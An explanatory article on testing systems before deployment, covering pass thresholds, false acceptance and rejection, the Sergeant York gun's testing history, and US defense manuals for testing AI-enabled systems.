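# Testing AI systems before deployment: pass thresholds, staged trials and the decision to field

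## What does it mean for an AI system to pass a test before deployment?

Testing an AI system before deployment means trying it out before anyone depends on it and comparing the results with a standard. Armed forces test sensors and weapons this way, developers of medical software test diagnostic tools, and AI companies test their general-purpose models. A system passes when it meets its pass threshold, a result fixed before the test that the system must either reach or stay below to proceed.

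When an AI system passes a test before deployment, the result applies to one version of the system, on the cases the testers tried and in the conditions they arranged. Any conclusion beyond that is an inference, and such inferences are hard to make for AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives several reasons: outputs are unpredictable in practice, small changes in input can alter them, and the models are often too complex and opaque to inspect. For the same reasons, the guidebook says, comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components.

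### Testing, evaluation and determination

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing and evaluation from the decision to deploy. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluators then judge those data against stated criteria. The decision to deploy, or "field" in military usage, is called the determination. It takes into account the evaluators' judgement, operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually made by someone outside the test organisation.

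DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a manual from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the US military's procurement staff, divides the same acts into five steps. First, testers ask what information the decision maker will need. Second, they work out what data would supply it and what results they expect. Third, they run the test. Fourth, evaluators compare the measured outcomes with the expected ones. Where the two differ, they have to find out whether the system really behaved that way or whether a bad instrument, a crude simulation or a faulty procedure produced the difference. Fifth, the decision maker weighs the findings against everything else known about the programme. US law also separates testing from evaluation. The statute, published on the federal site govinfo, defines operational test and evaluation as a field test and, in a separate clause, the evaluation of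 its results.

The separation matters because whoever decides on deployment can go against the test result. A buyer may turn down a system that met every threshold because a cheaper one did too, and a commander may field a system that fell short because there is no alternative. DAU leaves it to the decision maker alone to judge how much risk is acceptable. Thresholds also tend to cover one risk each, so someone still has to add the risks up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of how AI companies manage risk, finds that companies' safety frameworks often omit the rules for doing this or leave them implicit.

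### A detector of drones near an airfield

In a hypothetical example, an airport wants to buy a system that watches the sky with cameras and radar, uses a trained model to tell drones from birds and aircraft, and alerts the security desk. The contract requires the system to miss at most 1% of the drones that enter a protected zone reaching 3 kilometres from the runway. A drone counts as missed if it has flown inside the zone for 15 seconds without setting off an alert.

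The requirement includes the conditions of use. The drones are commercial models weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms. They may come by day or night, in rain or fog, among birds and departing aircraft, and the people at the desk are the airport's ordinary security staff working their usual shifts. The airport also limits false alarms to two a week, because a detector could otherwise catch every drone by sounding an alarm at everything. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that, for sensors in general, moving the detection threshold reduces either missed detections or false alarms and increases the other. The airport is asking for a 99% probability of detection, which is the guidebook's term for the fraction of real drones that the detector flags.

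Several groups have a preference about the test result. The manufacturer wants a pass because payment depends on it. The airport's managers also want a pass because they are tired of closing the runway whenever somebody reports a light in the sky. A rival bidder would prefer a failure, and so might some of the security staff if they expect to spend their nights answering false alarms caused by gulls. The aviation regulator has no stake in the sale but would have to answer for a collision, so it leans towards caution. These preferences can affect how even honest people read an ambiguous result.

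### Floors and ceilings

The airport's 1% is a performance floor, a threshold that a system must reach to show that it works well enough. The contract states it as a maximum, but missing at most 1% is the same as detecting at least 99%. A hazard ceiling is a threshold that a system must stay under because reaching it would signal danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two numerical ceilings from a developer's safety policy: the system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate should stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Many of the ceilings that companies set for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) concern capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone planning an attack.

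A weak test, one that brings out little of what is there to be found, tends to fail a system that must reach a minimum (a floor) and clear one that must stay below a maximum (a ceiling). If children must swim 25 metres before they may use the deep end of a pool, and the instructor watches for only ten seconds, even a strong swimmer will not have shown 25 metres and must stay in the shallow end. If a restaurant kitchen may open only when swabs show bacteria below a limit, and the inspector swabs only one clean corner, the swab will show very few bacteria and a dirty kitchen will open.

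"Weak" has a narrow meaning here. A test can also be poor because it is too easy, which inflates a system's score when the threshold is a floor. For example, a detector tried only on large drones at noon will look excellent. The number of trials is a separate matter, because its effect depends on the rule for reading the result. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing decision-support software with an application to health care, uses the same rule for floors and ceilings. Evaluators calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fits the data, and the system passes only if the whole interval lies on the right side of the threshold. A small sample produces a wide interval, which makes it harder to pass at either a floor or a ceiling. But the rule does not correct for a lack of effort by the testers. If they make a thousand half-hearted attempts to draw a dangerous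 answer out of a model, they will get a narrow interval around a figure that is too low.

A manufacturer whose detector failed because the test crew never learned to operate it will object and ask for a better test, but when a weak test clears a model of a dangerous capability, nobody who wants the model released has a motive to object. Richard and colleagues point out that developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of frontier systems, so evaluators mostly have to watch how a system responds to inputs they have selected. Capabilities and failures that those inputs did not reveal can emerge after deployment.

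### Kinds of test, stages and gates

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system, to find faults and check it against its specifications. In operational testing, typical users try a production-like system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it does its job. For the airport's detector, a developmental test might send a drone along a surveyed track and compare the alerts with the drone's own position log. An operational test would include the guard on the night shift, who has to notice the alert, believe it and reach the control tower in time to hold a take-off. A detector could flag 99% of drones on the surveyed track and still be useless at night because the guard has muted it.

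Who takes part in a test matters as much as where it takes place. DAU warns against "golden crews", hand-picked operators whose results reveal little about how ordinary units will perform. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, calls for typical operators and maintainers, an adequate representation of the threat, and end-to-end tests. Engineers often use "verification" for checking a system against its specifications and "validation" for checking it against the real need, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines both terms similarly. It also notes an unrelated meaning of "validation" that causes much confusion. In machine learning, "validation data" are examples that developers use to tune a model during training.

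Tests also differ in who chooses what happens during them. In a controlled test, the evaluator sets the cases, conditions and scoring beforehand. For example, the airport could fly 50 scripted approaches. In free play, a live opponent or user chooses what to do within stated limits. The airport could hire experienced drone pilots and tell them to reach the runway unseen by any legal means. People or systems assigned to make the tested system fail are called a red team. The Department of Energy's *Rules of Engagement for Exercise Players*, written for exercises with simulated weapons, are meant to keep control of the exercise "while allowing maximum free play" and to let evaluators monitor performance objectively. Free play is not limited to operational testing, as the guidebook on autonomous systems lists adversarial testing among the methods for developmental work.

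Organisations usually arrange tests in stages separated by gates, which are decision points with stated conditions for moving on. According to the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, one purpose of developmental testing is to assess whether a system is ready for its first operational test. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the US Air Force, describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, while one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails operational testing, it returns to developmental testing. The chapter questions whether such a clean division suits AI, because developers keep retraining models as conditions change.

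### False acceptance and false rejection

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. False acceptance means passing a system that does not meet the requirement, and false rejection means failing one that does. Both are errors by the evaluators, separate from the system's own errors. A drone detector makes an error each time it overlooks a drone, but false acceptance occurs only if the evaluators pass a detector that overlooks more drones than the requirement allows.

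Evaluators make these errors because the figure they measure differs from the true one. A detector that misses 2% of drones over the years may do unusually well in a two-week trial, while one that misses 0.5% may do badly because a flock of starlings flew past. Evaluators can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If the airport accepts only a measured miss rate below 0.5%, it will approve fewer bad detectors but reject more good ones. ISO/IEC (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, treats acceptance limits as a way to balance "consumer's risk" against "producer's risk". To reduce both errors at once, the airport needs to measure more accurately or run more test flights, which for a limit of 1% means several hundred.

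The names of the two risks suggest that the buyer is harmed by a false acceptance and the seller by a false rejection. That is roughly right for a floor, although an airport that wrongly rejects a good detector also remains without one. It is a poor description of a hazard ceiling, because if a company wrongly clears a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought or used it.

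### Why the criteria come first

Suppose the detector missed 12 drones in 600 flights in the airport's test. That is 2%, so it failed to meet the 1% limit. The manufacturer's engineer points out that 7 of the misses came in the 90 flights made in fog. Without those flights, the detector missed 5 in 510, just under 1%. A colleague says that 15 seconds was always a harsh time limit, and that the detector had caught 7 of the 12 drones after 30 seconds, which leaves 5 misses in 600. The airport's own manager questions the 1% limit because guards with binoculars surely miss far more than 2%. Each of them would turn the failure into a pass by changing the test's terms: the engineer changes which flights count, the colleague changes how long the detector has, and the manager changes how many misses are allowed.

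Any of these arguments might be sound, but nobody would have made them if the detector had missed 4 drones instead of 12. The rival bidder would instead have searched the same records for evidence against the detector, perhaps a bad week of night flights.

An inadequate system is more likely to pass by luck if its supporters can choose the analysis after seeing the results. Suppose the system has a 5% probability of passing any one analysis by luck, and its supporters can choose from 20 independent analyses. The probability that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of a single set of flights overlap, so the real probability would be lower, but still above 5%.

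*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a study of the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act, sets out the choices involved in setting an acceptance threshold: whether to use several metrics with a threshold for each, whether every relevant subgroup must meet the threshold, and what part of the range of measured values must lie above it. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, which leaves these choices open. *RISED* shows that the cut-off alone can change the result. In a worked example, a system fails at the framework's default limit of 0.05 for a measure of instability, but passes on the same data at a limit of 0.075. The framework accepts that the right limit depends on the setting, so a committee could defend either number after the fact.

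Testers therefore write the criteria down before anyone knows the result. According to the National Academies, the Air Force's master test plans contain thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. DAU wants the programme manager and the director of the operational test to agree on what counts as a failure and record it in the plan. The airport would need the same agreement about what makes a flight invalid. If evaluators may discard a run because a radar cable came loose, they should say so before they learn which runs the detector missed.

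Another, more mundane reason is that some data cannot be collected later. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should plan what evidence to gather together with the claims it may have to support, since information about failures and operating conditions may be lost for good if nobody records it from the start. If the airport logs alerts but not the drones that flew, it can count false alarms but can never calculate its miss rate.

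Criteria written in advance can be wrong, and people find this out by testing. Perhaps a 1% miss rate in fog was never achievable, or never necessary, because the airport hardly operates in fog. People can still make that argument after the criteria are fixed. The evaluators report that the detector failed its requirement and that most of the misses came in fog. The airport's managers, who make the determination, can then buy it anyway and post human spotters on foggy days. They can also rewrite the requirement, provided they test the detector against the new one with fresh flights.

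## How do armed forces test whether a new system is ready for use?

Armed forces usually have ordinary troops use the system in an operational test. The result is of little use if the evaluators report to the people who built the system, as they often did in the United States until Congress intervened.

### Why Congress created an independent test office

Before 1983 no single Pentagon office managed all operational testing. The Army, Navy and Air Force each planned, ran and reported their own tests under their own rules. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes test agencies that lost staff quickly, were often subordinate to the organisations developing the weapons, and almost never reported directly to decision makers. In 1971 Congress required the Department of Defense to start sending it operational test results. The Deputy Secretary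 of Defense then told the services to give the work to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users.

The people running weapons programmes have reasons to play down bad results. A programme manager wins promotion by getting a system to its next milestone, and so tends to treat faults as something to fix later. The staff may be right that they can fix them, but legislators cannot check this and may cut funding if they hear of a problem. Programmes in trouble may also have the smallest test budgets, because development has used up the money. Congress recognised in the early 1980s that programme staff had an incentive to conceal unfavourable data, and according to the panel, this was a primary motive for creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983.

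The law requires the director to give Congress and the Secretary of Defense an opinion on whether each major programme's testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The services need the director's approval before they begin the initial operational test. Until that test is complete, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a limited first run that supplies units for testing.

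In 1987 congressional auditors found that, although DOT&E was an independent office, its staff had observed too few tests in person and had copied many of their reports word for word from the services' own documents. DOT&E officials accepted the findings and blamed a staff shortage. The panel judged in 1998 that the office had corrected many of these faults, but staffing has become a concern again since the department's 2025 cuts.

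### From a requirement to a report

To show how testing worked in practice, the National Research Council panel invented a ship-based missile called QZ5 and gave it problems that real systems had experienced. QZ5 replaces an older missile and uses technology from QZ4, a land-based missile. The Navy can justify buying QZ5 only if a shot has a probability of more than 0.8 of hitting a particular enemy threat.

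US military requirements have traditionally set two values for a characteristic like this. The threshold is the least the service will accept, and the objective is the better performance it would like. For QZ5 the threshold would be 0.8, and the Navy might set 0.9 as its objective. A missile that hits 85% of the time would be acceptable, and the Navy could decide whether reaching 0.9 was worth the cost.

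Testers need more than a hit probability to plan a test, so they also write down critical operational issues, the questions about the system's mission that the test has to answer. For QZ5, they might ask whether a ship's crew can stop an attack with it, and whether the crew can keep it working through a long deployment. Each issue needs measures, such as the proportion of shots that hit, the hours of operation between failures and the repair time.

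The developmental and operational testers then set out the tests in a master plan, which they are supposed to begin very early. Under the procedure the panel described, DOT&E and the Pentagon office overseeing developmental testing had to approve this plan for the largest programmes. Later, more detailed plans specify the scenarios, the number of prototypes and the data to collect. In another of the panel's invented cases, a programme manager budgets for 15 scenarios with 5 prototypes each, and the testers have less than two years, including two to three months to analyse the data and write the report. If there is not enough money to evaluate some characteristic, the testers have to work out what they can still establish.

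Before the trial starts, a readiness review checks whether the system, the test range, the instruments and the crews are ready. This can save a great deal of money, since a breakdown on the first morning can waste a range booking and the time of several hundred people. Typical users then take over from the experts, who were the only users to have tried QZ5 up to this point in the panel's story.

Some events during a trial are hard to classify. If a missile fails to launch because a sailor connected the wrong cable, this could count against the missile, the training or neither. A scoring conference of about six to eight people, including testers, evaluators and representatives of the programme manager, decides which possible failures count. The panel points out that conference members may have interests in the outcome unrelated to the value of the system.

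The final report covers effectiveness, suitability and, where it applies, survivability. A system is effective if it can accomplish its mission, suitable if troops can operate, maintain and supply it in the field, and survivable if it can avoid or withstand attack well enough to keep operating. A missile that always hits its target but spends half its time under repair is effective but unsuitable. Senior acquisition officials then weigh the reports from DOT&E and the service's own test agency alongside the developmental test results, the cost and any change in the threat.

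### The Sergeant York air-defence gun

DOT&E's first years included a dispute over the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that had met most of its specifications. It had twin 40-millimetre cannons, directed by radar and a computer, on the chassis of an old tank. Its crew of three was meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of the guns for about $4 billion, according to *Sergeant York* (1986), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

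The Army wanted the gun quickly. It left the contractors largely alone during development, relied on components that already worked in other weapons, and put off much of the testing until after production had begun. The Army could order further batches at fixed prices on set dates, whether or not the gun had performed well. A check in the winter of 1981–82 did not show that Ford Aerospace, the winning contractor, had corrected all the known deficiencies. Officials approved the first batch anyway, because the gun met most requirements and seemed to be making progress. The Army's test agencies later stopped a longer test of reliability and maintenance because the prototype was unsuitable for testing.

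A short operational test in the summer of 1984 was too unrealistic and too small to be conclusive. In September the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, put off further production of the gun until better results were available. The decisive tests came in the following months, when the gun was already in its fourth year of production.

The Army first tested production guns against the contract specifications at three sites between December 1984 and May 1985. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87%. Army evaluators considered 7 of the 22 failures particularly significant. The system that powered and moved the gun ran for an average of 36 hours between failures, while the contract called for 260. No sound warned the driver that the turret was turning, which was dangerous if his head was out of the hatch. There were also problems with the radar, a fuze and identifying certain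 incoming objects.

From April to June 1985, testers ran an operational test of the Sergeant York gun in simulated combat. The Army had set a pass threshold in advance. The gun would count as effective if the force it protected lost 27 to 36% less to air attack than a force protected by the Vulcan, which the Sergeant York was meant to replace. The testers completed 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each.

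Army evaluators drew different conclusions from the Sergeant York gun's trials. The centre that ran the first evaluation thought that 51 trials under such varied conditions might be too few, so it gave more weight to the separate opportunities to engage an aircraft, of which the Sergeant York had more than 1,200. It judged the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency returned to the original criterion but excluded some trials in which the aircraft had posed no threat to friendly forces. The gun met the criterion on this smaller sample, although the agency acknowledged the criterion's limits. The Army's official position, completed on 22 August in the office of its civilian head, was that the gun performed significantly better than the Vulcan, with no mention of those limits.

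The Department of Defense objected to GAO's description of three separate evaluations. It said that the first report was never meant to be final, and that the Army had better data and analysis by the end. This may be true. It may also have been sensible to exclude aircraft that threatened nobody, but the agency did so when it analysed the trials. A stricter definition of a valid trial in the plan would have left less room for dispute.

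DOT&E used the same data and agreed that the Sergeant York improved on the Vulcan, but found that it did not adequately protect friendly forces. Helicopters could attack from beyond the gun's range, and it shot down too few of them. Both conclusions could be correct, because the Army's criterion measured losses relative to those with the Vulcan and set no limit on how high they could be. If a force lost 60 vehicles with the Vulcan and 40 with the Sergeant York, its losses would fall by a third, which is within the range the Army wanted, but it would still lose 40 vehicles.

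The gun was also unsuitable. It was supposed to be available 90% of the time but was available at most 64% of the time. The Army's test agency put the figure at 33% with waits for supplies and paperwork included. Repairs took two hours on average, against a limit of half an hour for a unit's own mechanics and an hour for the next level of support.

The Army also fired the gun at unmanned aircraft at White Sands in New Mexico. These live firings should have shown whether the shells destroyed targets, which mock combat cannot do, but the evidence from them was weak. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that DOT&E's first director, Jack Krings, wrote to a congressional critic, Representative Denny Smith, that the firings' limitations "were and still are significant". Krings thought that evaluators could take them into account. Smith questioned whether the gun had hit the aircraft or whether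 someone on the ground had blown them up by remote command. According to an editorial in the Los Angeles Times, he noted that none of the claimed kills showed smoke or fire before the aircraft broke up. Smith had not proved his suspicion, but a well-designed firing would have recorded what destroyed each target.

Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. He said the improvements over existing weapons were too small to justify the extra cost, and suggested the gun had never had the range to reach Soviet helicopters armed with modern missiles. He expected the cancellation to save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's "contractual specification requirements", the Los Angeles Times reported.

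The company's claim is hard to reconcile with the 22 missed specifications, but correcting all of them would not have protected the gun from a helicopter that stayed out of range. The contract's warranty likewise required Ford to correct any failure to meet the specifications under controlled conditions, but did not cover the gun's performance in operational testing. Similarly, according to Time, Congress would release production money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met or exceeded its contract specifications.

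Critics argued that real operational testing could have stopped the project well before the government had spent $1.8 billion on it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Postponing the tests also saved less time than the Army had hoped. It had planned to have the gun in service by October 1983, but by the end it was projecting March 1987. Even with that delay, the gun would have taken about ten years from start to service, compared with an average of nearly twelve for seven other major Army weapons. GAO also credits the fixed prices with keeping costs stable, but found that they put pressure on officials to continue production despite serious technical problems.

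### Should a test give a verdict or an estimate?

The Sergeant York's evaluators disagreed about a single comparison. The National Research Council panel thought operational testing in general relied too much on such comparisons. Most of the reports it examined compared an average or a percentage with a required value or with an older system's performance. The best also included a significance test, which calculates how surprising the results would be if some assumption about the system were true.

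One way to test a missile is to assume that its hit rate is below the acceptable minimum, and to pass it if it hits far more often than that assumption makes plausible. The panel found that analysts and decision makers often misread a pass. They took it to mean that the system probably met its requirement, when it means only that the results would be unlikely if performance were below the minimum. With few shots, even that minimum can be hard to rule out. Four hits in five shots is an 80% hit rate, but a missile that hits only 60% of the time would do at least that well about one time in three.

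A verdict also doesn't tell a buyer whether the system nearly failed, or how much better or worse it might really be. In one of the panel's examples, a missile reaches its required hit rate of 0.80 by hitting every time in three scenarios and only 20% of the time in the fourth. If the fourth is an attack at night, the Navy might refuse the missile, or buy it and use another weapon after dark, but it could not tell from the average alone that it had this choice.

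The Navy missile QZ5 shows how testing can go wrong. Some of its components fail in weather that is both cold and wet. QZ4 had the same problem, but nobody kept an archive of test results, so the officer planning QZ5's operational test does not know about it and leaves that weather out. The sample is small because missiles are expensive, and the test has only a 60% chance of revealing the reliability problems. Decision makers never hear this figure. They see that the missile passed its significance tests and approve full production. The Navy later has to withdraw it for 12 months for repairs.

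The developers already know that QZ5 has another weakness. Its hit probability falls to 0.3 when an enemy uses very large amounts of an obscurant, a substance such as smoke that hides the target. The operational test uses only modest amounts because extreme ones are rare. After the missile comes back into service, a potential enemy develops a stronger obscurant, and the Navy has to guess whether QZ5 will still work. The best guess is that it might, because it passed its test easily, but this turns out to be wrong.

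The panel wanted testers to report an estimate with a confidence interval for each important measure in each scenario. Testers should also explain how the purchase would be affected if the true value lay at either end of the interval. For a missile with an interval from 0.65 to 0.90, the Navy would have to consider whether 0.65 was acceptable. Because each scenario is tested with only a few shots, the panel suggested statistical methods that "borrow strength" from other scenarios, earlier tests and related systems. These methods depend on assumptions about how similar the scenarios are, which the panel wanted analysts to state and check. Simply adding developmental results to operational ones often gives a badly biased answer, because systems fail in different ways in the two settings.

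It also criticised how testers chose their error rates. Many accepted a 20% risk of false acceptance and a 20% risk of false rejection, mainly because they could not afford more trials. The panel rarely found anyone who had compared the consequences of the two mistakes. Buying a bad missile to protect a ship could do far more harm than delaying a good one, so there is no reason to set the two risks equal.

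The National Research Council also proposed a larger change, in which operational testing would stop serving mainly as a "final exam" and become a way of gathering information throughout development. In its second version of the QZ5 story, engineers learn about the cold and wet conditions from an archive of QZ4's tests. They run small trials with operational features early on and correct the design. The final test is shorter and cheaper, and the testers use it to find where performance starts to fall. Commanders learn not to rely on QZ5 where an enemy is likely to use heavy obscurants.

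The story is an illustration by people who favoured the change, and the panel admitted that it had seen little of the newer approaches at first hand. But one real case supported the same conclusion. The test manager of the Longbow Apache helicopter told the panel that his team had judged the aircraft against broad operational needs. A few individual characteristics failed, but the team considered them unimportant for those needs. The Sergeant York, by contrast, met most of its detailed specifications but could not do its job.

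### The case for keeping a pass threshold

The panel did not want to abolish significance tests or final decisions, and its account of incentives supports keeping a fixed threshold. It valued the objectivity of a significance test because so many people involved in a purchase want a particular result. An estimate with a wide interval lets them pick the figure that suits them. If the hit rate is somewhere between 0.65 and 0.90, a programme manager can cite 0.90 and a rival can cite 0.65. If both accepted a threshold before the test, at least one of them has to explain why it no longer matters.

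A decision that can go against the contractor may also affect how the contractor works. The National Research Council panel conjectured that without such a decision point, contractors would leave more problems unresolved and care less about their performance. The panel offered no data, but the early years of the Sergeant York are consistent with its conjecture. Production dates did not depend on any demonstrated result, and officials repeatedly judged progress good enough to continue. When GAO urged caution, the department replied that the technical risks did not justify a delay.

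However, the panel observed that systems were "almost never terminated" because of a test, and thought they should not be. Testing usually led to more development instead. A threshold that never stops a programme in practice may still cause harm if people design the test around it and stop looking for problems elsewhere. Requirements also tend to be optimistic, because ambitious ones help get a programme approved. A system may then fail a threshold that nobody needed it to reach, and officials who waive it for good reasons will find the next waiver easier.

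Most of these objections concern badly chosen thresholds and reports that state only whether a system met them. A navy could require an overall hit rate of 0.80 and at least 0.60 in every scenario, and still ask for the estimates and intervals. The missile that failed in the fourth scenario would then not pass. This approach requires more trials, because testers need enough shots in each scenario to tell a rate of 0.60 from a lower one. The Sergeant York test could have added a ceiling on the force's total losses to the comparison with the Vulcan without extra trials.

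### Applying the method to AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out how to run operational tests of systems that contain a trained model. It explains that people write the decision rules of conventional software by hand, while an AI model's logic comes from patterns in its training data. Even repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Testers therefore have to examine the data and the training process as well as the finished system.

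The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

| Dataset | What it is for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers teach the model with it | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers check learning and adjust the settings that control it | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the trained model's capabilities and limits | Both |
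| Independent test | Testers judge how the model will perform in operation | Testers only |

The independent test set must share no examples with the other three sets, and the testers must withhold it from the developers. Developers who can see the examples can keep adjusting a model until it handles them well, without making it any better at the task. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat, because developers who try fifty versions and keep the one with the best score are selecting partly for luck.

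Besides being secret, the independent set must represent the way troops will use the system, and it should allow for false or corrupted inputs. It should include some examples similar to the training data and others that differ from it, to show how the model performs when circumstances change. It can contain both real and synthetic data. Under the manual, the set is also expected to grow over time. This helps because any secret test set gradually becomes less independent, as developers learn something about its contents each time testers return a score or describe a failure.

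Testers must also define adequacy criteria, which are standards for judging the test itself. The Department of Defense gives two examples. Testers can measure how similar the test data are to the training data, because a test made of near copies would mostly measure what the system has memorised. They can also check whether the data contain the combinations of features that occur in operation. Test data for the airport's drone detector described earlier might include many foggy flights and many night flights but none on a foggy night. If testers counted each condition separately, they would miss this gap. The manual sets no threshold for either measure, so each programme has to decide how much similarity to allow and how much coverage to require.

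A model can do well on all of this and still be of little use to the people operating it. The manual calls studying the people and the system together human-machine teaming. Evaluators have to find out how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was designed for. They also examine whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Some of the evidence may come from measuring the operators' thinking and physical state. A radar operator who accepts every alert after a week of accurate ones may pass a test of ordinary use, so testers need to include some false alerts.

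Training does not always end when the system enters service, and the world that the model learned from also changes. The master plan must therefore state which measures testers will evaluate again, for example after a new sensor is added or the threat changes. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger another operational test. Testers must support both monitoring for drift in the incoming data and a way to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. Engineers sometimes compress a model to fit the computer in a vehicle. This can matter even without further training, and the manual requires evaluators to consider the effect.

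This testing depends on access to the system, so the manual asks test organisations to work with programme managers on contracts that give testers the training data, the model's architecture and its trained parameters. Such contracts matter because companies' claims to proprietary information had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses. The study also describes a more basic difficulty, which is that programmes may not recognise that special test procedures apply to them. When the Pentagon's AI centre asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre itself counted several hundred that did. Budgets or politics may explain some of the lack of replies.

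The procedures in the December 2024 manual mainly cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, as a drone detector typically does from labelled images. The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots. The department intends to add both when it has mature procedures for testing them. Until then, the manual has no operational test procedure for a unit that wants a language model to draft its orders. The problem is greater for AI agents, because their open-ended tasks make it hard to list the operating conditions.

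### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks cover developmental testing, an earlier stage, and much of their advice on acceptance starts with the requirements a system must meet. According to the guidebook on autonomous systems, requirements for their behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. A requirement that a robot vehicle "drive safely near civilians" has several of these faults. Testers cannot pass or fail the vehicle until somebody decides how close it may come to a person, at what speed and in what surroundings.

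A precise requirement can also be too expensive to test. For example, a limit of one serious error in ten million decisions is clear, but testers who can afford to test only ten thousand decisions cannot use it as an acceptance criterion unless they find some other kind of evidence. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems therefore recommends that testers help with requirements early and make sure that each one has a workable test programme. It also suggests supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of a system. Like the manual, it leaves the particular problems of generative AI to later releases.

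The autonomous systems guidebook also lists certification by task, which allows a system to be approved for one job without being approved for everything it might be able to do. Porter and colleagues compare a similar idea to the training of hospital doctors. They would train a system in all its skills but first approve only the least risky one, for use under supervision. While working, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier capabilities, and evaluators would use those records to decide whether to extend its permissions. This evidence comes from real situations, but the recorded actions are never carried out, so evaluators can't see how an enemy or a bystander would have responded.

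Armed forces use adversarial testing mainly because an enemy will respond to a new system. The 2024 manual includes some of this in live-fire testing, which traditionally examines what happens when weapons hit a vehicle or its target. For AI, these tests must now include attacks such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an enemy manipulates inputs to deceive it. A fixed list of attacks can give testers a clear pass threshold, but opponents will look for attacks not on it. Porter and colleagues propose measuring how quickly opponents can find a new way to exploit a system and how quickly its defenders can counter it. On this measure, a system that testers can fool today might still be fit to field if its developers can repair it within a day and a new attack takes a month to find.

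## How is a pass threshold chosen and fixed in advance?

Evaluators can base a pass threshold on what the task needs, what the system now in use or a competent person achieves, how much risk people will tolerate, or the failure rate at which the harm of using the AI system would outweigh the benefit. Thresholds set in these different ways can differ by a factor of ten for the same AI system, so it matters which basis evaluators use.

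### Four grounds for a threshold

The time limit for the airport's drone detector follows from the task. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 150 seconds to cover the 3 kilometres to the runway. If the detector raises an alert within 15 seconds, the guard and the tower still have more than two minutes to hold a take-off. The 1% limit on missed drones is harder to derive this way. The airport would always prefer 0.1%, and nothing about take-offs makes 1% good enough. A clear threshold follows from the task only if better performance stops being useful at some point. Otherwise, people tend to set an ambitious number, as US weapons programmes did.

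It is easier to set a numerical threshold by comparison with a person or an existing system, but that person or system may perform poorly. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites three studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Software that only matched the lowest figure would miss about two in three cases. The existing system also misses cases among people who are not examined, and fewer than half of diabetes patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. If half of them attend and doctors find 73% of the cases among those they examine, the system finds about 37% of all cases.

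Developers can also compare a new version with the previous one. A 2022 update of IDx-DR, the software that Abràmoff and colleagues tested, had to be equivalent to an earlier version, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a page drawn from regulatory records. The developer reused data from the original trial, which avoided recruiting new patients but provided no evidence of how the update would perform on them. Performance can also decline over repeated comparisons of this kind. If each version is allowed to be two percentage points worse than the last, five updates can lose ten points without failing a test. Developers can avoid this by comparing every version with the original.

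Evaluators can set a pass threshold by working backwards from the level of harm a regulator will tolerate. Suppose 50 drones a year enter an airport's protected zone, one undetected drone in 500 hits an aircraft, and the regulator will tolerate one collision in 1,000 years. A drone detector may then miss at most 1% of drones. If 500 drones enter each year, the limit falls to 0.1% for the same tolerated risk. The calculation also ignores the risk of having no detector, which in the original example is one collision every ten years. A detector that misses 2% of drones would fail the test, but unless the airport had some other protection, rejecting the detector would leave the risk 50 times as high as using it.

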